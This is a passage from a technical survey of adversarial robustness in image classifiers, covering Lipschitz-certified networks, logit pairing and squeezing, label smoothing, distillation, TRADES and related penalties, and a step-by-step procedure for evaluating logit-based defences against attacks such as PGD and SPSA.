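The bound takes little computation. The power method estimates a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. During training, Leino and colleagues ran about five rounds per step, starting each time from the previous result. An estimate from so few rounds may be too low, so they ran the method until it converged before certifying. The bound then stays fixed, and certifying an image takes one ordinary pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, they certified the whole test set in 0.4 seconds.

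They also replaced the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with MinMax, which sorts the network's internal values in pairs and keeps them all. The share of CIFAR-10 images that were both correctly classified and certified rose from 51.0% with the better of two ReLU versions to 58.4% with MinMax.

### How loose the bounds are

The next table compares the global upper bound on the slope of the logit margin with the average of the steepest slopes that a search found in the balls around 100 test images. Both are measured under the ℓ2 norm.

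| Data set | Training | Global upper bound | Average local slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 54,000 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | With the "no answer" class | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 12 million | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | With the "no answer" class | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 22 million | 40.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | With the "no answer" class | 12.5 | 0.8 |

The global bound was about 125,000 times the local slope for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about four times the local slope for the network trained with the bound. In the network trained with the bound, a margin of 15.8 × 0.141 = 2.2 was enough to certify an image.

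Some of the remaining difference is real, because a network can be steeper in one place than in another. Leino and colleagues therefore also searched for the steepest slope anywhere. In the networks trained with the bound, the steepest slopes they found were 83% of the bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny ImageNet. If they could have lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to the slope they found, certified accuracy would have risen from 58% to about 64%.

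This comparison did not include an adversarially trained network. Yang and colleagues, who used different norms, found that adversarial training cut the slope near CIFAR-10 images from 426 to 26. The same proportional reduction would lower the global bound of 12 million to about 740,000, which is still far too high to certify anything. Neither the min-max objective nor the pairing penalties directly penalise large spectral norms, although pairing may reduce them to the extent that smaller logits lead to smaller weights. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, so a network can be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it.

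### Whether a smooth classifier can be accurate

If images of different classes were very close together, a limit on the slope could make high accuracy impossible, because the logits would have to change quickly between them. Yang and colleagues measured how close such images are in four data sets by finding, for each image, the nearest training image from another class. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found.

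| Data set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Any two images with different labels are more than twice epsilon apart, so their epsilon-balls don't overlap. For SVHN, this required removing three of the 73,257 training images, including two copies of one image with different labels. Restricted ImageNet also had a few duplicates and noisy images.

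Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and locally robust with radius r. The classifier scores each class by dividing its distance from the input by r, then chooses the class with the lowest score. Suppose the classes are 0.212 apart, so that r = 0.106. A cat picture has a score of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for "dog". A perturbation of 0.031 can change each score by at most 0.031/0.106, or 0.29. The cat score is at most 0.29 and the dog score at least 1.71, so the label stays the same. The distance to a class never changes by more than the input does, so the same limit on how fast the scores can change holds everywhere, not just near the images.

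The construction requires the distance to every possible cat picture, which nobody can compute. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the closest training image. This classifier gets a test image wrong when the closest training image belongs to another class, which can happen even if every training image of another class is at least 0.220 away. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured samples rather than whole classes, so a larger sample could contain closer pairs, although they expect such pairs to be rare.

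Leino and colleagues addressed the concern that a global bound might certify fewer images than separate local bounds. They proved that if a classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, another classifier can give those points the same labels and certify them all with a single global constant. The second classifier's decision boundary runs midway between neighbouring points with different labels. Its score is the distance to that boundary divided by ε, positive for one class and negative for the other.

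For the five training points of the one-feature example, this boundary is at 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7. With ε = 0.1, the score is (x − 0.55)/0.1, which has a slope of 10 everywhere. A point is certified if the absolute value of its score exceeds 10 × 0.1 = 1. The points closest to the boundary, 0.4 and 0.7, have scores of −1.5 and 1.5, so the global constant is enough to certify all five.

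This theorem removes one objection to global bounds, but it applies only to a fixed set of points and guarantees nothing about new images. Neither proof shows that training will find such a classifier. Leino and colleagues also note that a trained network could have a small enough Lipschitz constant even if the product of its spectral norms is too large to prove it.

### Comparing two copies of a network

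Exact verification avoids the product of spectral norms by analysing the network on two inputs at once. The verifier makes two copies of the network with the same weights and gives them inputs x and x′. It requires every value of x′ to be within δ of the corresponding value of x, then looks for the largest difference between the outputs.

A mixed-integer linear program can express this problem. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and everything else is linear. A network with 32 hidden units has 64 of these variables across the two copies, so there are up to 2⁶⁴ combinations. A solver can rule out most of them without checking each one, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of these variables in the worst case.

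Wang and colleagues timed two exact methods and their own approximate one on small networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars.

| Hidden units | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 seconds | 1 second |
| 32 | over 24 hours | 74 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 seconds |

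The approximate method gives an upper bound on the largest output difference. On the networks with up to 32 units, this bound was about 13% to 40% above the exact value. The method tracks the difference between the two copies at every hidden unit, as well as at the inputs and outputs. In the toy network with two inputs between −1 and 1, the hidden units range from 0 to 1.5. Without tracking the hidden differences, a layer-by-layer calculation can only bound the output difference at 1.5. Input changes of 0.1 alter each hidden unit by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so tracking these differences lowers the bound to 0.3, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

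Wang and colleagues used this method to analyse an MNIST network with 5,824 hidden units in 3.5 hours. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, they proved that one of the class scores can change by at most 1.52, and they found a change of 0.52 using PGD. If this bound applied to every class, any image with a logit margin above 3.04 would keep its label. However, 2/255 is about 1/38 of the usual MNIST epsilon of 0.3.

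A later version, *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), replaced the solver with calculations that run on a graphics card. The paper tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with about 1,400 to more than 10,000 hidden units. It also added the size of the certified output change to the training loss. In a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment, this made the certified change more than ten times smaller than ordinary training with a weight penalty, but lowered test accuracy.

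### Certified accuracy since 2021

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with proven local robustness at a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Leino and colleagues' networks had the following results in 2021, with all radii measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Data set | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
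| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The true robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network therefore lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. The underlying classifier labels another 18.6% of the test images correctly, but the network assigns them to the "no answer" class. An earlier method that trained with local Lipschitz bounds certified 51.3% at the same norm and radius, so the simpler global bound did better in practice as well as in theory.

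Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. The proof depends on the size of the majority. The guarantee is only probabilistic, and evaluators usually accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The method can also take up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took more than ten hours in the comparison by Leino and colleagues. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still lists randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certified ℓ2 robustness.

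Much of the later work on Lipschitz networks has tried to tighten the layer-by-layer bound. Orthogonal matrices are useful for this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product is also 1, however deep the network is. A logit margin of 0.2 then certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.2/√2, or about 0.141. In 2021, a method that used orthogonal layers certified 59.1% of CIFAR-10 images within a radius of 36/255.

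Keeping the matrices orthogonal made training slow, and most Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion. Their method changes each matrix by a small rotation at every training step, which keeps it almost orthogonal. Approximation errors still build up, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

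Hu and colleagues also removed convolutions, which most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a single-channel convolution, with images wrapped around at the edges, preserves every distance only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels horizontally or vertically and mixes the results with orthogonal matrices.

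They report higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet, the improvement was up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Accuracy also kept rising with network size, whereas gains in earlier designs had levelled off. That radius is small for such large images. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 change of 1 alters each value by only 0.0026, less than one grey level.

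These ℓ2 figures are not comparable with the 73.71% that the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores under attack at an ℓ∞ epsilon of 8/255, because each limit allows changes that the other forbids. A change within that ℓ∞ limit can have an ℓ2 length about 12 times the certified radius of 36/255.

The small RobustBench network allows a fair comparison because it was evaluated at the same ℓ∞ epsilon of 8/255. Its proved accuracy is 32.24%, about 41 points below the leading network's 73.71% accuracy under attack. Other certified networks may do better, so this gap is not a general estimate of the accuracy lost to certification. The leading network has no comparable proof, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere below 73.71%.

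### Whether certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that certification is "necessarily futile". They base this on a published definition, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within some set around that input. They formalise this as strict global robustness, which no useful classifier can satisfy.

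But their formula is stricter than the definition, because it requires the same epsilon everywhere, while the definition allows the size of the set to vary between inputs. In their one-feature classifier, the boundary is at about 0.6946. The label at 0.4 is constant within a distance of 0.29, and the label at 0.69 is constant within 0.004. Every input that is not exactly on the boundary has some guaranteed radius, which can be found by subtraction. Their argument shows only that no single positive radius works for all inputs.

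They also assume that the classifier must label every input. The networks of Leino and colleagues can leave some inputs unlabeled, which is how they satisfy a global condition without giving every input the same label.

The objection is right that nobody can guarantee in advance that the next image will have a useful certified radius. On CIFAR-10, 41.6% of the test images were misclassified or lacked a certificate at a radius of 36/255. A Lipschitz network can at least flag a missing certificate when the image arrives, so that a person or another system can take over. It cannot detect a wrong answer with a large margin, because a certificate proves only that the answer is stable, as Brau and colleagues point out.

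## Choosing and checking a defence that uses logits

A Lipschitz network can certify an image when the ratio of the logit margin to the network's slope is large enough. Logit pairing, logit squeezing and several newer defences train on the logits directly, but they don't control this ratio. A designer therefore has to check whether such a defence moved the decision boundary or only changed the size of the logits.

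### Why the scale of the logits matters

Rescaling all of a network's logits changes the penalties without moving the decision boundary. In the earlier example, a clean image had the logits (4, 1, 0) and its altered version had (2, 3, 0). Halving all of these logits lowers the squared difference from 8 to 2, but the network still gives the altered image the wrong label.

Summers and Dinneen showed that the pairing penalty always pushes the scale down. Suppose all logits share a positive factor γ, and one class has the unscaled logits a on the clean image and b on the altered one. Its share of the penalty is ½γ²(a − b)², which has the derivative

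γ(a − b)²

with respect to γ. This is positive whenever a and b differ, so gradient descent lowers γ. If the pairing penalty were the whole objective, γ = 0 would be a perfect solution, with every logit equal to zero. The cross-entropy loss prevents this because it falls only when the true class leads.

Expanding the squared difference shows the same effect in another way:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(x′)‖² − 2 f(x)·f(x′).

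For the example, this is 17 + 13 − 22 = 8. The first two terms penalise the size of the logits, as squeezing does, and only the last term compares the two images.

Scale also affects the direction in which PGD moves. If z_k is the logit of class k and y is the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = Σ p_k · ∇(z_k − z_y), summed over the wrong classes k.

Each wrong class therefore pulls the attack towards itself with a weight equal to its probability. At the logits (4, 1, 0), where the first class is correct, the second class has 73% of the wrong classes' total weight and the third has 27%. If we multiply the logits by 0.1, the weights become 52% and 48%. If we multiply them by 10, the second class has more than 99.99%. Small logits make PGD push towards all the wrong classes at once, even if it can reach only one. Large logits make it push almost entirely towards the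 wrong class with the highest logit, until rounding turns the gradient into zero. Scaling the logits far enough in either direction can therefore weaken an attack without moving the decision boundary.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this problem in text classifiers. A classifier is miscalibrated when its probabilities don't match how often it is right. Networks whose confidence was always close to 1, or always close to 1/C with C classes, seemed much more robust to a standard attack. Their confidence varied so little between inputs that it gave almost no information about which changes were helping the attack, so the attack's search became extremely slow or failed. The paper argues that this may explain some of the gains credited to adversarial training on text. Text attacks change words instead of pixels, but an image attack that relies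 on probabilities can fail for the same reason.

### Penalising the size of the logits

The strongest attacks by Mosbach and colleagues left CLP and logit squeezing with almost no robustness. The evidence that smaller logits help is better for networks that also use adversarial training.

Summers and Dinneen trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ epsilon of 0.03. ALP lowered the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02, which reduced their standard deviation by about 30%. Adding a squeezing penalty to adversarial training without pairing produced, at the best strength, slightly more than half of ALP's gain against 10-step PGD. Adding the same penalty to ALP lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, probably because ALP had already shrunk the logits enough. The experiment suggests that smaller logits account for much of ALP's advantage over adversarial training,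 but ten steps are too few to show how much of that advantage is real robustness.

Four trained networks were tested with longer attacks. The last row of the table combines adversarial training with label smoothing, blended pairs of training images and a modified logit pairing penalty, which penalises the difference between the two sets of logits separately from their size.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
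|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, clean images only | 86.9% | 41.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 46.1% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined logit methods | 68.5% | 51.4% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

ALP's lead over adversarial training was 3.1 points under 1,000 steps of PGD but 0.7 points under SPSA, which needs no gradients. The combined method's lead shrank from 5.9 to 2.5 points. Summers and Dinneen inferred that both methods probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD don't reveal. They still believed some of the gain was real. But they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so ALP's remaining 0.7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

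Small logits may also be a result of robustness rather than its cause. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training shrinks the logits without any penalty on their size. Margins in their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were most often near zero and seldom above five, far smaller than in ordinary networks. The two kinds of network also differed in which images they classified confidently. When the researchers ranked each class's images by confidence, an average of 11.8% had very different ranks in an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. A penalty on size can reproduce the small logits but does not specify which images should get the larger ones. Seguin and colleagues therefore thought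 it unlikely that simple penalties could create robust networks.

A more recent penalty works in the opposite direction. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, reward a network for a large gap between the probability of the true class and those of the other classes. For probabilities p_k, true class y and K classes, they measure the gap as

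√( Σ (p_k − p_y)² / (K − 1) ).

Probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give 0.55, and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) give 0.11. The reward applies only to adversarial examples that the network already classifies correctly, because widening the gap on misclassified ones could further lower the true class's probability. Fakorede and colleagues report that it improves both adversarial training and TRADES under AutoAttack, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low confidence itself makes a network robust.

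### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target that the network learns instead of adding a penalty. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so the loss keeps falling as the logits move further apart. With smoothing strength s and K classes, the target is 1 − s for the true class and s/(K − 1) for each of the others. For ten classes and s = 0.75, the targets are 0.25 and 0.083. The loss is lowest when the true class's logit leads every other by ln(0.25/0.083), or about 1.1. Summers and Dinneen measured a total logit range of roughly 1.2 in a network trained this way, compared with 20 in an ordinary one.

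Label smoothing uses no adversarial examples and adds almost nothing to training time, yet its first results were remarkable. It gave 41.7% accuracy against 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10, less than five points below adversarial training, and reduced clean accuracy by only half a point. Goibert (2019) reported improvements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN against four attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*.

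Summers and Dinneen's own further tests undermined the result. Accuracy fell to 34.4% after 20 steps of PGD and to 7.2% after 1,000. It was also much lower on other data sets, at 4.4% on SVHN and 0.9% on CIFAR-100 after only 10 steps. A smoothing strength of just 0.01 raised accuracy against the single-step attack from 6.1% to 38.3%, which is suspicious because such a small change in the targets seems unlikely to move the decision boundary so far. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also concluded that label smoothing brings no real or stable robustness. The defence failed mainly against attacks that used larger steps, restarts and different starting points.

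Smoothing held up against transfer attacks. Summers and Dinneen generated adversarial examples on five separately trained networks, and the label-smoothed network correctly classified at least 66.7% of the examples from each. Accuracy was still 60.8% when they generated the examples with 1,000 attack steps on another label-smoothed network. They concluded that smoothing has a place as a black-box defence. However, SPSA, a black-box attack that needs only the network's output scores, reduced accuracy to 8.9%. Smoothing therefore gives little protection if an attacker can send many images to the network and read its scores.

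Many adversarially trained networks also use smoothed labels. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites evidence that moderate smoothing improves robustness but too much reduces it. To show how smoothing can mislead an evaluator, the paper builds Mask-AT, a network that combines smoothing with adversarial training. The smoothing masks the gradients near the data, so ordinary attacks fail and measured robustness is too high. An evaluator should therefore not assume that adversarial training rules out gradient masking.

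### Distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence proposed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues in 2016, failed because of the scale of its logits. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. During training, Papernot and colleagues divided the logits by a large number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They left out the division at test time, so the logits were very large and the gradients often rounded to zero. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon found adversarial examples for the distilled networks with attacks that worked on the logits.

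Distillation has worked better as a defence when the teacher is robust. Seguin and colleagues built on earlier work in which a student trained only on clean images gained most of the robustness of its adversarially trained teacher. Their teacher, a ResNet-18, had 74.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.5% under the first two attacks of AutoAttack. The student had the same architecture and learned to match the teacher's logits on clean images.

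To test which parts of the teacher's logits the student's robustness depended on, they altered the logits before training. They kept each image's k largest logits in place and either shuffled the rest among the remaining classes or replaced them with their average. Shuffling leaves the size of the logits unchanged but loses the information about which wrong classes the teacher scored higher. Even slight changes of this kind could reduce or eliminate the student's robustness.

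A student trained on shuffled targets was less robust than one trained on the originals. This is stronger evidence against the scale explanation than the collapse of label smoothing, because the two students should have been equally robust if small logits were enough. Label smoothing gives all wrong classes the same target, so it can't supply the information that shuffling removes.

The main limitation is that someone still has to train a robust teacher with adversarial examples. The student is not trained on adversarial examples, so its robustness needs to be tested separately from the teacher's. Seguin and colleagues tested most of their networks with only part of AutoAttack, but they tested a few with the full suite and got similar accuracy.

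### Pairing the outputs with TRADES

TRADES, the best-established pairing method, minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p(x) and p(x′) are the probabilities for the clean and altered images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p_i(x) · ln(p_i(x)/p_i(x′)) over all classes. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The number β sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

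The divergence between the probabilities given by the logits (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0) is 1.06. Halving all the logits lowers it to 0.37, so a penalty that compares probabilities still depends on the scale of the logits.

The released ALP network had an objective of the same form and still collapsed on ImageNet. TRADES usually searches for the altered image with the largest divergence and applies the penalty to the image it finds, while ALP reuses an image chosen for its high loss. TRADES also tends to give the penalty a larger weight, such as 5 or 6 compared with 0.5 for ALP, although the weights aren't directly comparable because the two penalties measure different things. No experiment described here shows which difference matters most.

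Of the pairing methods, TRADES has the best surviving evidence, since it outscored adversarial training under AutoAttack in both RobustBench and *PRBench*. One weakness is that when the network misclassifies a clean image, the penalty pulls its prediction for the altered image towards the same wrong answer. MART, a later variant of adversarial training, treats misclassified images differently.

### Logit-oriented adversarial training

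In *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (2024), Yin and Ruan add two penalties to existing training methods, hoping to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. The first penalty compares how much the probabilities of the wrong classes vary on clean images that the network classifies correctly with how much they vary on clean images that it misclassifies. The direction of this penalty reverses between the start and end of training. The second is a form of ALP that uses probabilities. It applies to misclassified images during the first pass through the data and to correctly classified images in roughly the last ten passes.

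Their strongest tests used CIFAR-10 with one million synthetic images and an ℓ∞ epsilon of 8/255. The table gives each score first without either penalty, then with both. "TRADES, squared error" replaces the divergence with a squared difference in probabilities.

| Network and method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 86.17% → 88.46% | 58.47% → 59.00% | 54.65% → 53.87% |
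| ResNet-18, TRADES, squared error | 86.52% → 86.85% | 59.74% → 60.08% | 54.61% → 55.06% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 84.86% → 87.05% | 58.51% → 61.67% | 51.70% → 51.92% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 88.87% → 90.67% | 63.16% → 63.57% | 59.44% → 58.74% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES, squared error | 88.66% → 89.45% | 63.78% → 64.17% | 58.85% → 59.54% |
| WideResNet-28-10, MART | 88.83% → 90.18% | 62.91% → 66.03% | 57.08% → 58.07% |

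Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD rose in all six comparisons. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in four and fell in the two that used ordinary TRADES. For MART on the smaller network, accuracy rose by 3.2 points under PGD but only 0.2 points under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have made the method appear to improve robustness in every case.

A similar pattern appeared without synthetic images. On ResNet-18, the penalties raised TRADES's accuracy against the single-step attack by 4.6 points but lowered it against 20-step PGD by 1.6 points. Yin and Ruan presented the 4.6-point gain as an improvement in robustness, but a network that gets better against a weak attack and worse against a strong one may be masking its gradients.

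The pairing penalty itself seems useful in this setting. Yin and Ruan also trained each network with only the first penalty, and adding the pairing penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack in five of the six comparisons. With the squared-error version of TRADES, the first penalty alone lowered accuracy by about two points, and adding pairing raised it by more than that. The best reason to use the full method is its higher clean accuracy, since its largest gain under AutoAttack was one point.

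### Pairing against unfamiliar attacks

A newer penalty aims at attacks that the network hasn't met in training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, add

λ · max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, averaged over the training images,

where x′ is any allowed alteration of x and the distance is the ℓ2 norm. The search looks for the largest difference in logits, which may occur at a different point from the highest loss. In practice, they used a single step for this search to save time.

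They justified the penalty with a bound. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average losses under two kinds of attack, and let d₁ and d₂ be the furthest that each attack can move an image's logits. If the loss changes by at most M₁ per unit of distance between logits and never exceeds M₂, then with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (the average of d₁ + d₂ over n images) + M₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / (2n)).

The last term accounts for sampling error. With 10,000 images, a maximum loss of 1 and ρ = 0.05, it is about 0.014. The bound suggests that if neither attack can move the logits far, the network's performance against the two attacks can't differ much.

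However, the bound applies to loss, not accuracy. Dividing all the logits by ten also divides d₁ and d₂ by ten. The losses under both attacks then move towards ln K, the loss of a network that gives all K classes equal probability, and the difference between them shrinks. The predicted labels stay the same, so one attack may still cause far more mistakes than the other. A count of mistakes can't replace the loss in the bound because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite M₁.

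Dai and colleagues tested the method with four attacks on CIFAR-10. Two are the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with limits of 0.5 and 8/255. StAdv shifts parts of the image slightly, and ReColor changes its colours. The first two rows of the table are for networks trained only against the ℓ2 attack. The researchers then fine-tuned these networks, adding the other attacks one at a time. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

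| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 91.17% | 69.70% | 28.41% | 2.08% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| ℓ2 only, with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 34.00% | 48.23% | 65.46% | 31.27% |
| Fine-tuned on all four | 86.64% | 68.76% | 36.02% | 44.81% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
| Fine-tuned on all four, with penalty | 87.62% | 68.14% | 36.39% | 58.50% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

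When the network had not yet trained on three of the four attacks, the penalty raised accuracy against all four from 1.24% to 31.27%. After fine-tuning, its advantage was 5.5 points, mostly from StAdv, where accuracy rose by 13.7 points. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points against ℓ∞ and fell by 0.6 against ℓ2. Dai and colleagues used full AutoAttack for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but only 20 steps for StAdv and ReColor, so the largest gains come from the weakest tests. Given ALP's record, the StAdv and ReColor tests are worth repeating with more steps and restarts.

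The penalty adds very little accuracy against the attack used in training. In a separate comparison, networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks were 50.98% accurate against them without the penalty and 51.47% with it, while clean accuracy fell from 85.53% to 83.18%. Pairing each image with an adversarial copy raised accuracy across twelve kinds of attack from 1.31% to 5.52%, and pairing it with a randomly perturbed copy raised it to 8.36%. But random pairing lowered accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack to 40.59%.

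A designer who knows all four attacks in advance can instead train from scratch on the most damaging of the four for each image. This gave 37.44% accuracy against all four, 2.5 points more than fine-tuning with the penalty, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. The penalty is most useful when new attacks appear after training and there isn't time to retrain from scratch.

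### Logit terms in single-step training

Pairing penalties are also used in single-step adversarial training, where catastrophic overfitting can suddenly remove nearly all robustness against multi-step attacks. *SORA* (2026) lists two earlier methods that penalise changes in the network's function near the training images. A 2020 method uses the Euclidean norm, and a 2021 method uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which can measure the changes across a whole batch at once. If a penalty keeps the outputs smooth, one gradient step is more likely to find a damaging point.

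Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, address the collapse mainly through the choice of norm. They found that it tends to occur when a few pixels dominate the gradient, because an ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount and so points in a very different direction from the gradient. Their method chooses a norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for each image, moving towards ℓ2 when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. On ImageNet at epsilon 6/255, ordinary single-step training collapsed to 0.08% accuracy under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. The adaptive norm gave 19.79%, without noise or any extra penalty.

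They also tried a version with a noisy starting point and a consistency term that penalises differences in logits. Averaged over three training runs, it reached 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best single-step methods. They followed the protocol of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which tests fast training methods under the same conditions. The score is credible for the whole recipe, but it can't be attributed to the logit term alone because the noise and the adaptive norm also contributed. The ImageNet result shows that a network can avoid the collapse without such a term.

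### Using logits to detect attacks

After training, a classifier can also use its logits to decide whether to give an answer. The simplest detector rejects any input whose logit margin is below a threshold. Seguin and colleagues found that a large margin was a strong sign of robustness in adversarially trained networks, though not in ordinary ones. So a small margin can be a useful warning if the network is already fairly robust.

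However, the input that reaches the detector may already be adversarial. In the worked example, the altered image has the logits (2, 3, 0), so the wrong class has a margin of 1 over the true class. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the wrong answer. PGD usually continues to raise the loss after the label has changed, which tends to increase this margin. An attacker who knows the threshold can also search for images that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts.

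More elaborate detectors have failed in a similar way. In 2019, Kevin Roth and colleagues proposed adding random noise to an image and checking whether the differences between its logits changed unusually. Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated this test in 2020 by searching for adversarial images whose logits matched those of a clean image from another class, so that the logits' response to noise also looked normal.

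The "no answer" class of Leino and colleagues uses the margin more reliably because its threshold comes from a proven bound on the slope. However, an attacker can still make the network decline to answer. Anyone evaluating a detector should therefore attack the classifier and the detector together, and report how many clean images the detector rejects.

### A procedure for checking a logit-based defence

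The results above suggest a practical order for testing a new logit term.

1. **Train a fair baseline.** Use the same architecture, data, training attack and number of passes, and remove only the logit term. Then compare the two methods at equal clean accuracy. Summers and Dinneen's combined method gained 2.5 points under SPSA but lost 7.3 on clean images, so its higher score alone doesn't make it the better choice. For TRADES, changing β gives a range of networks with different clean accuracies. A logit term is useful if it gives higher accuracy under attack than the TRADES network with the same clean accuracy.

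2. **Use an attack loss that doesn't depend on scale.** The difference-of-logits-ratio loss in AutoAttack meets this condition. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, describe it as complementary to cross-entropy, so it makes sense to run both. The evaluator can also multiply the logits by 0.1, 1 and 10 and repeat the cross-entropy attack. If the scores differ, the attack is failing at some scales, and an image should count as robust only if it survives at all of them.

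3. **Vary the steps, step sizes and restarts for both networks.** Continue until accuracy stops falling, and add an attack that needs no gradients. The change in the gap between the networks is as informative as the scores themselves. ALP's lead fell from 3.1 points to 0.7 when Summers and Dinneen changed the attack, and MART's gain in the tests by Yin and Ruan fell from 3.2 to 0.2. With 10,000 test images and accuracy near 50%, each score has a sampling error of about half a point, and separate training runs add further variation. A gain of 0.2 points is too small to support a choice between methods.

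4. **Report the margin relative to the slope.** Suppose one network has a margin of 3 on an image, and its margin can change by at most 60 per unit of distance. A second has a margin of 0.6 and a maximum slope of 6. The first margin is five times as large, but the guaranteed radii are 3/60 = 0.05 and 0.6/6 = 0.1, so the second network can guarantee its label at twice the distance.

For a network without a useful proven bound, the evaluator has to search for the steepest slope in the ball around each image, so the radius in the last step is only an estimate. The ratio of margin to slope can still show what a logit penalty has done. If the penalty halves both the margins and the slopes, the network has probably only changed its scale. If the slopes fall by more than the margins, the boundary may have moved away from the images, which a stronger attack can test.
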